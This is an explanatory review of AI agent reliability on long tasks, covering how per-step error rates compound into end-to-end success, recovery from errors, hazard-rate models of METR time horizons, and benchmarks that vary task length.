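# Per-Step and End-to-End Reliability of AI Agents, and What Users Expect of Long Tasks

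## Steps, whole tasks and the two success rates

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as editing files, running code or using websites. A chatbot mainly answers questions in conversation. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, an analysis of how people use OpenAI's agent Codex, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues describe the difference as delegation, in which the user hands over a job of many steps and the agent works through it with outside tools. An agent's reliability can mean how often it gets a single action right or how often it gets the whole job right. On long jobs these two rates can be very far apart, and a person who knows only one may badly misjudge the other.

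### One job in twenty steps

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to reconcile last month's twelve supplier invoices with the firm's bank statement, and the agent does this in twenty steps. The first two are opening the invoice folder and downloading the statement. The next twelve are reading the invoices, one step per invoice, and recording the supplier, date and amount. In the last six, the agent matches invoices to payments, converts the one invoice in euros, lists the unpaid invoices, adds up the total owed, writes a short report and sends it to the bookkeeper.

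Suppose the agent copies one amount as 1,540 instead of 1,450 and does everything else correctly with the figures it has. The invoice no longer matches its payment, so the report lists it as unpaid, the total is wrong, and the bookkeeper may well pay the supplier twice.

A step is one action or decision by the agent. The per-step success rate is the share of steps the agent gets right, which in this run is 19 out of 20, or 95%. The end-to-end success rate is the share of whole tasks whose final result is correct, and this task counts toward it as a failure.

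Researchers who measure end-to-end success have to decide what a correct final result is. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 153 everyday tasks on live websites, such as making purchases, booking appointments and applying for jobs. Its software blocks the last request before it reaches the website, and an AI judge compares what the agent tried to submit with what a person submitted for the same task. The agent may take any route, but one wrong key field fails the run. The best of eight models from early 2026 passed 33.3% of the tasks. Some runs failed because the website blocked the agent as a bot or the agent stopped before the final click, rather than because of a mistake in a step.

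The gap between the two rates appears across the research. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that agents that get the large majority of their tool calls (single requests to an outside program) right still often fail the whole task. In TravelPlanner, a test of trip planning, agents meet most of a trip's constraints far more often than they meet all of them.

So telling the owner of the firm that the agent is "99% accurate" is ambiguous. It could mean that the agent gets 99% of steps right. If errors are independent, a twenty-step job would then come out right about 82% of the time, and the owner should expect roughly two bad reports a year. It could also mean that 99 reports in 100 are right, which, on the same assumption, requires an error rate of about one step in 2,000.

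A per-step success rate means little unless the reader knows what was counted as a step, because a step has no standard size. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, counts single tool calls in part of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, count whole editing instructions, each of which took 8 to 12 tool calls on average when they gave their models tools. If the invoice job has twenty steps and the agent gets 95% of them right, splitting each step into five smaller ones gives a hundred steps and a per-step success rate of about 99%, even though the agent performs no better.

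### The product rule

The arithmetic that links the two rates is short. Let p be the chance that the agent gets any one step right, and let n be the number of steps. Assume that the task succeeds only if every step does. Assume also that errors are independent, meaning that the chance of an error at one step does not depend on what happened at other steps. Then the chance P that the whole task succeeds is p multiplied by itself n times:

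P = pⁿ

| Per-step success rate | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

The figures on the diagonal (0.95²⁰ = 36%, 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37%) are nearly identical because in each case the agent makes an average of one error per run (5% of 20, 1% of 100, 0.1% of 1,000). Some runs contain two or three errors and others none, and for long tasks the share with none is close to 1/e, or 36.8%, where e is the base of natural logarithms. As a rule of thumb, most runs will fail if the error rate multiplied by the number of steps is near one.

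By the same rule, an agent must average no more than about one error in 950 steps to have a 90% chance of finishing a hundred-step task. When the steps differ in difficulty, P is the product of their separate chances, so one hard step can greatly reduce it. Nineteen steps at 99% and one at 70% give 58%. Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that, in a closely related model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

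Engineers knew this rule long before anyone built an AI agent. They call it Lusser's law, after the German engineer Robert Lusser, and apply it to machines whose parts are in series, meaning that the machine works only if every part works. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) traces the law to the V-1, the German flying bomb of the Second World War. By its account, the first ten V-1s all blew up at launch or fell into the English Channel, although the builders had taken great care over the quality of the parts. Lusser concluded that the reliability of the whole equals the product of the reliabilities of the parts, so a machine with very many good parts can still be unreliable.

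Writers on AI agents have adopted the law almost unchanged. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a design for more reliable agents, uses the same formula and gives its results as one reason better models alone will not be enough. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) claims that even with a small per-step error rate, agents that work reliably on short tasks will almost certainly fail on long ones.

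An agent may notice an earlier error and undo it, which researchers call recovery, whereas the parts of a flying bomb cannot repair one another. An agent's errors also may not be independent. In the software runs studied in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents erred on 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step and on 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is a simple baseline to compare the data against.

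A single end-to-end success rate also can't confirm that errors compound across steps, because some per-step rate p will fit any result. *Less Is More* (2026) tested chatbots that answer questions about program code. One version, an agent built on the model Qwen 72B, took 4.8 steps on average and reached the right result 25.0% of the time, against 58.3% for a different method with the same model. The paper suggests compounding as an explanation for the gap, noting that even 90% accuracy per step would bring such an agent down to roughly 59%. But the 90% is illustrative rather than measured, and working backwards from the 25.0% gives about 75% per step. The paper acknowledges that it did not isolate compounding by experiment. Testing the explanation would require separately measured per-step rates or tasks of several lengths.

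### Time horizons

In much of the evidence on long tasks, task length is measured in human working time instead of steps. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours.

The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and people often misread it. The two hours describe how hard the task is, not how long the agent runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The 50% also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every task. In METR's example, an agent built on GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about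 a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two users with jobs of the same length could therefore accurately report opposite experiences with the same agent.

A model's time horizon also depends heavily on the success rate at which it is stated. Ord cites METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, which had a horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate but 15 minutes at 80%. Horizons have since grown so much that METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure any above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

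### What users see of agents

Most people get to know agents by trying a few small jobs, not through tests of this kind. Even among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, long unbroken runs are rare. Anthropic measured turns, the time from when the agent starts work to when it stops, and found a median of about 45 seconds. At the peak in early January 2026, only the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than about 45 minutes. A turn is not a whole task, and a programmer may steer a day's work through dozens of short turns, correcting mistakes in between, but the programmer then learns only how well the agent does with help.

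Under the product rule, a few small trials could mislead a user. If an agent has a 95% per-step success rate and a user tries it on five jobs of three steps each, the chance that all five go well is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. Nearly half of such users would see a perfect record, and would then hand the invoices to an agent that gets a twenty-step job right 36% of the time.

Laban and colleagues found a similar decline in a simulation of delegated office work, though the scores did not fall as simple compounding would predict. They had 19 language models edit real documents and then reverse each edit, so that a perfect model would return the original. In one task, the model splits a charity's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. After two interactions, one edit and its reversal, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same, 91.5 and 91.1 out of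 100, for how closely the document matched the original. After twenty interactions, GPT 5 scored 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 scored 64.1. A user who judged by the first scores would have expected far too much of both models. Compounding those scores over ten rounds gives about 41 and 39, which is too low for both and far too low for Kimi K2.5. This comparison is loose, because the score measures how much of a document survives and is not a success rate. Neither the model nor the user would have noticed many of the errors at the time.

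Meanwhile, people are delegating more to agents. Newer Claude Code users let the agent act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session they do so in over 40%. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold over the first half of 2026. Experienced Claude Code users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to be supervising differently rather than losing interest in supervising.

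### Three questions

Researchers can test whether errors compound as the product rule predicts by examining logs of agents' steps and testing agents on tasks of different lengths. To find out whether users misjudge how often long tasks succeed, researchers have to ask them what they expect and compare the replies with measured rates. The answers to these two questions do not automatically determine what developers and evaluators should tell users.

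The claim that users expect too much of agents on long tasks is still a hypothesis. The argument for it is that errors multiply and people are bad at multiplying, but each step of that argument could be wrong. Suppose the rule gives 36% for the invoice job, but the agent catches most of its own slips and delivers a correct report 80% of the time. An owner who expected 70% has then underrated the agent, without doing any arithmetic. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate the probability of conjunctive events, those that happen only if every one of several things happens, but whether people do the same when judging an AI agent needs to be shown.

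A per-step success rate of 99% could be accurate and still mislead the owner. An end-to-end rate is more informative, but one from programming tests may not be a good guide to how the agent handles invoices. The owner needs to decide whether to check the report before anyone pays a supplier.

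## The mathematics of a long chain of steps

### Feasible length and required accuracy

The product rule, P = pⁿ, turns a per-step success rate p and a number of steps n into a chance P of finishing the whole task. The owner of the small firm may have the opposite problem. If four reports in five have to be right, how long a job can the agent take on? Writing s for the required success rate, setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives

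n = ln s / ln p

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this number the horizon length. It depends on the same assumptions as the product rule. The table rounds it to the nearest step.

| Per-step success rate | 50% of tasks succeed | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 steps | 4 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 105 | 10 |
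| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 1,054 | 100 |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right can take on tasks of about 69 steps if its owner accepts a 50% chance of success, but only 22 steps if the owner wants an 80% chance.

Solving for p instead gives the accuracy that a task of known length demands:

p = s^(1/n)

An agent needs a per-step success rate of 99.9% to have a 90% chance of finishing 100 steps, and 99.99% to have a 99% chance. When errors are rare, the highest tolerable per-step error rate for a task of n steps is about 0.69/n for a 50% chance of success and 0.105/n for a 90% chance.

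The feasible length is therefore almost inversely proportional to the error rate, so a small gain in p can increase it greatly. Raising p from 90% to 91% adds less than one step to the 50% horizon, while going from 98% to 99% adds about 35 steps and going from 99% to 99.9% adds more than 600. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that short-question tests can give a false impression of slowing progress. An agent that improves from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75% gains less each time on a short test, but its 50% horizon doubles each time, from 69 steps to 138 and then to 277.

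Because of the same sensitivity, a small error in the measured per-step rate causes a large error in the forecast. If an evaluator measures 99% but the true rate could be anywhere from 98.5% to 99.5%, the 50% horizon could be from 46 to 138 steps.

### LeCun's argument against long outputs

The best-known use of the rule in AI concerns language models. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each in light of the ones before, which is called autoregressive generation. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher then at New York University and Meta, argued in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), that this method can't work for long answers. His slide concluded that such models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers.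 An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If e were 1%, an answer of 500 tokens, about a page, would be right 0.7% of the time.

LeCun was open about the main assumption, independence. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from the same month, he calls it "a very strong assumption", and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that his September 2025 slides stated it next to the formula. When Fridman asked whether a model trained mostly on true text would be pulled back towards the truth, LeCun said no. He argued that developers can train a model on the questions most people ask, perhaps 80% of them, but the prompts people could write vastly outnumber those in any training set.

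Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent and that no error can be repaired. The size of the error rate e matters just as much, and the formula does not determine it. A 500-token answer will be right 90% of the time if e is about 1 in 4,750. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could look up and add 2,176 numbers in one go and get the correct sum at least 80% of the time. Under the product rule, that would mean at most one uncorrected error in roughly 9,750 steps. Even if LeCun's formula holds exactly, the length at which failure becomes almost certain may be far beyond the length anyone needs.

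A more general formula needs none of the disputed assumptions. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write the chance of getting through n steps as

P = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

where each h is a hazard rate, the chance that the task fails for good at that step, given that it has not failed before. This is true of any agent on any task. LeCun's formula is the special case in which every hazard equals e, so the disagreement comes down to how large the hazard is and how it changes during a run.

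### Recovery

Many replies to LeCun start from models' ability to correct themselves. In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a 2023 forum debate, the writer Gwern pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can give a wrong answer, detect the mistake and revise it, so the chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer. Another participant replied that a long text also takes the model further from its training data, which makes its ability to produce sensible text less certain.

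The effect of recovery on an agent is easy to calculate. Suppose the agent errs on 1% of steps but undoes 90% of its errors before the task ends. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 37% without recovery. If e is the error rate and r is the share of errors the agent undoes, then

P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that undoes half its errors would finish 61% of these tasks, and one that undoes 99% would finish 99% of them.

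In this formula, correcting nine out of ten errors improves reliability exactly as much as making a tenth as many. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* argues that developers should concentrate on catching the first error rather than on lowering the error rate. This advice depends on which is easier to improve, and the paper argues that agents currently recover from errors so rarely that there is a lot to gain.

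Better models may not fix a larger share of their errors. *The Horizon Gap* describes a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its errors without outside help. The strongest model answered 94% correctly but fixed only 16.7% of its errors, possibly because they were harder to see. Even so, e(1 − r) gives a final error rate of about 5% for the strongest model and 25% for GPT-3.5.

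Such recovery slows the exponential decline but doesn't stop it. The agent that undoes 90% of its errors is back at 37% when the task has 1,000 steps, because the formula assumes that a fixed share of errors is permanent. Miranda proposes testing a different model, in which a run can go off track and return at any later step. Suppose that at each step, a run has a 1% chance of going off track if it is on track, and a 25% chance of returning if it is off. The chance of being on track then settles at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01), or 96%, and is the same after 100 steps as after 10,000.

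Most real tasks probably fall between these cases, because some errors can be corrected only for a while. If the invoice agent copies an amount wrongly, it has a good reason to look again when no payment matches. Once it has sent the report and the bookkeeper has paid the supplier, it is too late to correct the error. Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. In their illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% survive. Extending the same calculation to 1,000 steps gives a survival rate of about 1%, so even with good recovery, a small chance of irreversible failure makes very long tasks unlikely to succeed.

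An outside check can help with some of the errors that a model would not recover from on its own. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) answers the compounding argument partly by suggesting that a program wrapped around the model could verify each step and go back when it finds an error. The program needs a way to tell that a step is wrong, which is easier to provide for code with tests than for a supplier's invoice.

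### Unequal difficulty

The product rule also assumes that one value of p applies to every run. Suppose that an agent gets every step right on half of its 100-step jobs, which are easy, and 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average per-step rate is 99%, so the rule predicts 37% success. But all the easy jobs succeed and so do 13% of the hard ones, so the overall success rate is 57%. At 1,000 steps, the rule predicts almost no successes, while the actual rate is 50%.

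The rule goes wrong here because the errors bunch together. One error is enough to fail a run, so if the average number of errors stays the same, bunching them into fewer runs leaves more runs with none. In the extreme case, if 1% of runs go wrong at every step and the rest never do, the success rate is 99% at any length. Any variation in p between runs makes the true success rate higher than the one calculated from the average p, which follows from Jensen's inequality.

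*Beyond pass@1* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion. It infers from success rates falling faster than expected on long tasks that errors are positively correlated, and says that correlation makes failure exponentially more likely than independence does. This can't be true in general, since the extreme case above has the strongest possible correlation and hardly any failures. A faster decline requires a hazard that rises during the run, which correlation alone doesn't produce.

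Unequal difficulty also makes the average hazard fall over the course of a run, even though the agent hasn't become any more careful. In the example with easy and hard jobs, the average chance of failure at the first step is 1%. By step 100 most of the hard jobs have failed, and 88% of the jobs still running are easy, so the average chance of failure at the next step has dropped to about 0.2%.

Differences between the steps of a single run have the opposite effect. An average of 99% could come from 99 steps that always succeed and one that always fails, in which case no run succeeds. In a less artificial example, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to find a route through a network in which several paths lead away from the start and only one reaches the goal. The usual training method shows a model the correct earlier moves while it learns each later one. Trained this way, the models easily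 learned the later moves, which only require following a single connection onward, but failed to learn the first move. A model that picks at random among five paths will succeed 20% of the time, whether the path has five moves or fifty. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that checking for errors afterwards is of little use in such a case, because the model never learned a good plan.

### Errors that breed further errors

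An error can make the next one more likely, for example because the agent builds on a wrong figure. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple approximation. If q is the error rate when everything so far is correct, and every earlier error adds a fixed amount c to the chance of another, then the error rate at step t is roughly

q(1 + c)^(t−1)

With q at 1% and c at 2%, the error rate reaches 7% by step 100, and the average run contains about three errors instead of one. The paper presents this only as an intuition and fits neither number to data. The formula also stops working once the predicted rate approaches 100%.

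Even if each error makes later errors more likely, the chance of a perfect run stays the same. A run with no errors so far still has a 1% chance of error at each step, so 37% of runs still get through 100 steps without one. If a single error ruins the task, later errors make no difference. They matter when a task can succeed despite a few errors, or when the agent could have recovered from one error but not from five.

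It also distorts predictions made from an average. The software agents described earlier erred on 3.0% of steps after a correct step and on 40.4% after a wrong one. If those rates applied throughout a twenty-step job, the agent would err on 4.6% of steps on average, and the product rule would give a 39% chance of a perfect run. The true chance is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. An evaluator who has only the average would underestimate both the chance of a perfect run and the number of errors in the other runs.

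Experiments have found the effect in some models. Sinha and colleagues gave models a false record of their own earlier answers, and the more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models' next answers were. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models trained to reason at length before answering were unaffected, even when every answer in the record was wrong.

A hazard that rises even in error-free runs makes long tasks much harder. Some of the models Sinha and colleagues tested lost accuracy over 100 turns even when their earlier turns contained no errors. Suppose an agent's hazard climbs steadily from 0.5% at the start to 1.5% at step 100 and keeps climbing at that rate. The agent finishes 100 steps 37% of the time, the same as an agent with a steady 1% hazard. But it finishes 200 steps only about 5% of the time, against 13% for the steady agent.

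### Steps that do not matter

Not every mistake spoils the result. If the invoice agent opens the wrong folder before finding the right one, or words its report awkwardly, the bookkeeper can still pay the right amounts. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make this the centre of their reply to LeCun. They divide the n tokens of a text into k key tokens, on which the meaning depends, and the rest, and replace the single error rate with two:

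P ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

They argue that e_non falls towards zero as the text gets longer, because the context makes ordinary words easier to predict, and that k grows more slowly than n. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended much on distant context.

The effect of length depends on how k grows with n. If k is always a tenth of n, the chance of success still declines exponentially, though ten times more slowly. If k grows with the square root of n, then a text of 100 tokens has 10 key tokens and one of 10,000 has 100. If the error rate on key tokens is 1% and errors elsewhere don't matter, the shorter text is right 90% of the time and the longer one 37%. If k stops growing, extra length no longer raises the chance of failure.

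The weak point is e_key, the error rate on the steps that matter. Suppose 10 steps in 100 matter and the agent errs on 1% of steps overall. If errors are spread evenly, it succeeds 90% of the time. But the steps that matter may also be the difficult ones. If all the errors fall on those 10 steps, the error rate there is 10%, and success falls back to 35%. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one test, so their gentler curves are based on argument rather than fitted to data. The curves also describe tokens, whereas an agent's steps are actions, and a larger share of those may be essential.

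### Ord's half-life

All these effects act at once in a real task, and an evaluator can seldom measure them separately. Ord took a different approach in 2025 and asked what the overall curve looks like. He measured length in human working time, as METR does, and proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of it. A constant hazard makes success fall exponentially:

P = 2^(−t/T)

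Here t is how long the task takes a person and T is the agent's 50% time horizon. Ord calls T a half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. In this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The model is also memoryless, so an agent that has correctly done six hours' worth of a job is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in the first.

The half-life determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the half-life, or about a third. The 90% horizon is about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For an agent with an eight-hour half-life, these horizons are 2 hours 35 minutes, 1 hour 13 minutes and 7 minutes, respectively. METR had found that horizons were doubling every seven months. Ord calculated that, at that pace, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon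 did.

Ord drew his curve over METR's results for six agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related research. METR's own curve had two adjustable numbers, while Ord's has one and fits about as well overall, better for some agents and worse for others. He compared the curves only informally, without a statistical test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ord's curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

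He took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts, any of which can make the whole task fail, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The second inference is weaker, because an agent that undoes a fixed 90% of its errors also has a constant but lower hazard, and its curve has the same shape. A good fit shows the rate of lasting errors but gives little information about how many errors the agent made and repaired.

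Ord points out that halving the hazard throughout a task doubles the horizon at every success rate, whatever the shape of the curve. METR's estimates of the horizon's doubling time were almost the same at 50% success (212 days) and 80% success (213 days), as one would expect if newer agents had a lower hazard at every stage.

Human success rates did not fit the half-life model well. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to 6% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%. People may have been better at correcting their mistakes. Ord also noted that the data combined people of different ability, which would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant hazard, just as mixing easy and hard jobs does.

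### A hazard that declines

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a model that lets the hazard change. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published the following month, described the analysis and accepted that it probably overturned his own hypothesis. Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It adds one number, k (unrelated to the k in Arbuzov and colleagues' formula), to the half-life model:

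P = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original curve. The hazard rises with time when k is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out, and falls when k is below 1. Ord was persuaded by the finding that k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, because an extra parameter always improves the fit. Most models had a k of around 0.6, which means the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the task doubles in length. For people, k was about 0.37.

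The table shows what each value predicts for tasks shorter and longer than the 50% horizon.

| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| One quarter | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Half | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| The same | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
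| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents do better than Ord's original half-life model predicts on tasks longer than the 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. An agent that succeeds on half of one-day jobs would succeed on 35% of two-day jobs rather than 25%. But a user who wants reliable results has to pick shorter jobs than the original model suggested. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon instead of a third. For an agent with an eight-hour 50% horizon, the 80% horizon drops from 2 hours 35 minutes to 1 hour 13 minutes. METR's estimate of the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about a quarter, which lies between the two predictions.

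A lower k is therefore neither better nor worse in itself. A person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Newer models improved by lowering the hazard throughout a task, with little change in k. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average. Its estimated k was similar to that of other agents, which he found puzzling and thought might be due to noise.

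METR's data can't establish that agents become safer as they work, although the title of Ord's essay suggests it. The results compare tasks of different lengths, and nobody observed the hazard falling within a single task. Ord had warned in an earlier paper that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, pooling them would make a constant hazard on each look like a declining one. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports what looks like the reverse, with per-step accuracy falling from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. The two findings are compatible because the 44% includes steps taken after an agent had already gone wrong, whereas Hamilton's hazard concerns only whether and when a task fails.

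The predictions are least certain at the high success rates that matter most for unsupervised work. Hamilton found that METR's two-parameter curve, the log-logistic, fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves give similar results around the 50% horizon, where there is plenty of data, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that nobody knows which is right and that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

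## Benchmark tests that vary the length of the task

To find out whether errors compound as the formulas predict, researchers need tasks that get longer without getting harder in other ways. In most benchmarks, the long tasks are different jobs from the short ones, so agents may fail more of them because of the length or because the work itself is harder. Some recent tests avoid this problem by chaining similar subtasks or by repeating edits on one document. Another approach is to label every step of long runs and see what follows an error.

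### Chains of up to twenty subtasks

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on work with application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. The researchers work at Postman, which makes API tools. Each subtask begins with something broken. In one, a nightly download fails because its access token has expired, and the agent has to renew the token, fetch the latest reading and report its value and reference number. The benchmark contains 241 single subtasks and 226 chains of up to 20 subtasks, set in 13 simulated systems. The tools and the difficulty labels stay the same as the chains get longer.

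An agent must pass two checks. The software first looks for evidence that the agent made the right requests, usually by tracing a value that only the correct route can produce. It then compares the agent's final answer with the correct one, field by field.

The models passed 92.9% of single subtasks and 60.9% of 20-subtask chains. No model passed a 20-subtask chain in two of the eleven worlds that had them. Excluding those two worlds, the pass rate for these chains was 74.4%.

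Wan and colleagues then calculated the product rule's prediction for each model in each world by multiplying the success rates of the individual subtasks. For chains of two subtasks, the prediction and the result were almost identical (84.4% and 84.3%), although large errors in individual worlds cancelled out. For chains of 20, the rule predicted 41.4%, 33 percentage points too low. Using the overall average of 92.9% for every subtask would have given an even worse prediction, 23%.

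Part of the gap comes from the way the software grades a chain. An agent gets one condensed goal centred on the last subtask, not a separate instruction for each of the twenty. The software checks only that subtask's result and the earlier results that later work depends on. Wan and colleagues deliberately kept such dependencies sparse. In the nine remaining worlds, the median successful run on a 20-subtask chain took only 14 tool calls, so agents must have skipped many subtasks that they would have had to complete when tested on each one singly.

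By a rough calculation, the prediction of 41.4% corresponds to a success rate of about 95.7% per subtask. At that rate, an agent that had to get only seven subtasks right would succeed about as often as these agents did. If the grade on a typical chain effectively depends on seven subtasks rather than twenty, the grading would explain the whole gap, and the errors could still be independent.

Wan and colleagues offer another explanation, that success is correlated within a world. A model that completes the early subtasks in a world tends to complete the later ones too, so failures cluster in particular worlds rather than occurring independently. They don't estimate how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

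Across all lengths, no model passed 18 of the chains, and 17 of those came from the two worlds where the software checks the middle of the chain most strictly. This suggests that the grading strongly affects the scores. Some of the steps checked in those worlds don't appear in the agent's instructions, so the zero scores may be partly unfair. But excluding those worlds leaves only the ones with lighter checking, so the 74.4% probably overstates how often an agent would succeed if every intermediate result counted, as all twelve amounts do in the invoice job.

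The failures were also unevenly spread. On the nine remaining worlds, 219 of 855 runs failed. In 169 of them (77%), the agent brought the simulated system to the correct final state and failed only on the final answer, by giving a wrong value, leaving out a field or not submitting the answer in the required form. But 167 of those 169 failures occurred in two worlds, where the models passed 4.2% and 17.9% of their runs, so the 77% figure does not show that agents generally lose track at the end of long jobs.

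In the other seven worlds, the same figures imply that the models passed about 92% of the 20-subtask chains, almost exactly their success rate on single subtasks. Under this grading, length itself lowered the success rate very little. Most of the decline came from two chains that ended in an answer the agents could rarely give. Wan and colleagues similarly argue that a longer chain is more likely to include a subtask the agent cannot do.

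### What happens after a mistake

Pass rates for whole chains can't show whether one error leads to another. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* examines this with 2,518 agent runs on software repair, work in a computer terminal and biological data analysis. Every step in the software and terminal runs, which averaged 28 and 33 steps, is labeled correct or incorrect. A step counts as an error if the agent commits to a decision that is wrong given the evidence it has at the time and leads away from a solution. Just reading a file doesn't count, and neither does a reasonable decision that turns out badly.

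After a mistake, the software agents' error rate rose from 3.0% to 40.4%, and the rate in terminal work rose similarly, from 5.3% to 58.1%.

Even so, about 60% of software steps taken straight after an error were correct. These steps didn't necessarily fix the error, because an agent can act sensibly on false information. If the invoice agent has recorded the wrong amount, the total will be wrong even if it adds correctly. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step was correct in itself, so a user who checked only that step would have seen nothing wrong.

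For this reason, the paper counts an agent as having recovered only if it makes a mistake and still solves the task. The software agents recovered in 72% of runs with a mistake, and the terminal agents in only 19%. The software agents did better even though they overlooked the error when reasoning in 76% of cases, while the terminal agents usually noticed theirs. But software projects come with tests that fail when the code is wrong and pass once it is right. The terminal tasks gave less feedback of this kind, and the agents often stayed stuck on a problem they knew about.

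Recovery can affect the success rate more than the error rate does. Suppose the error rates after a correct step apply from the start of each run, and every run without an error succeeds. A 28-step software run then has a 43% chance of containing no error. If the agent recovers in 72% of the runs with errors, it succeeds 84% of the time. With the terminal agents' recovery rate of 19%, it would succeed 54% of the time. The terminal agents, which make errors more often and have slightly longer runs, would succeed about 32% of the time.

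In about 43% of the failed runs, the annotators found no single decisive mistake, and the failure built up gradually. Analyses of the first mistake leave these runs out, so the recovery figures don't cover them.

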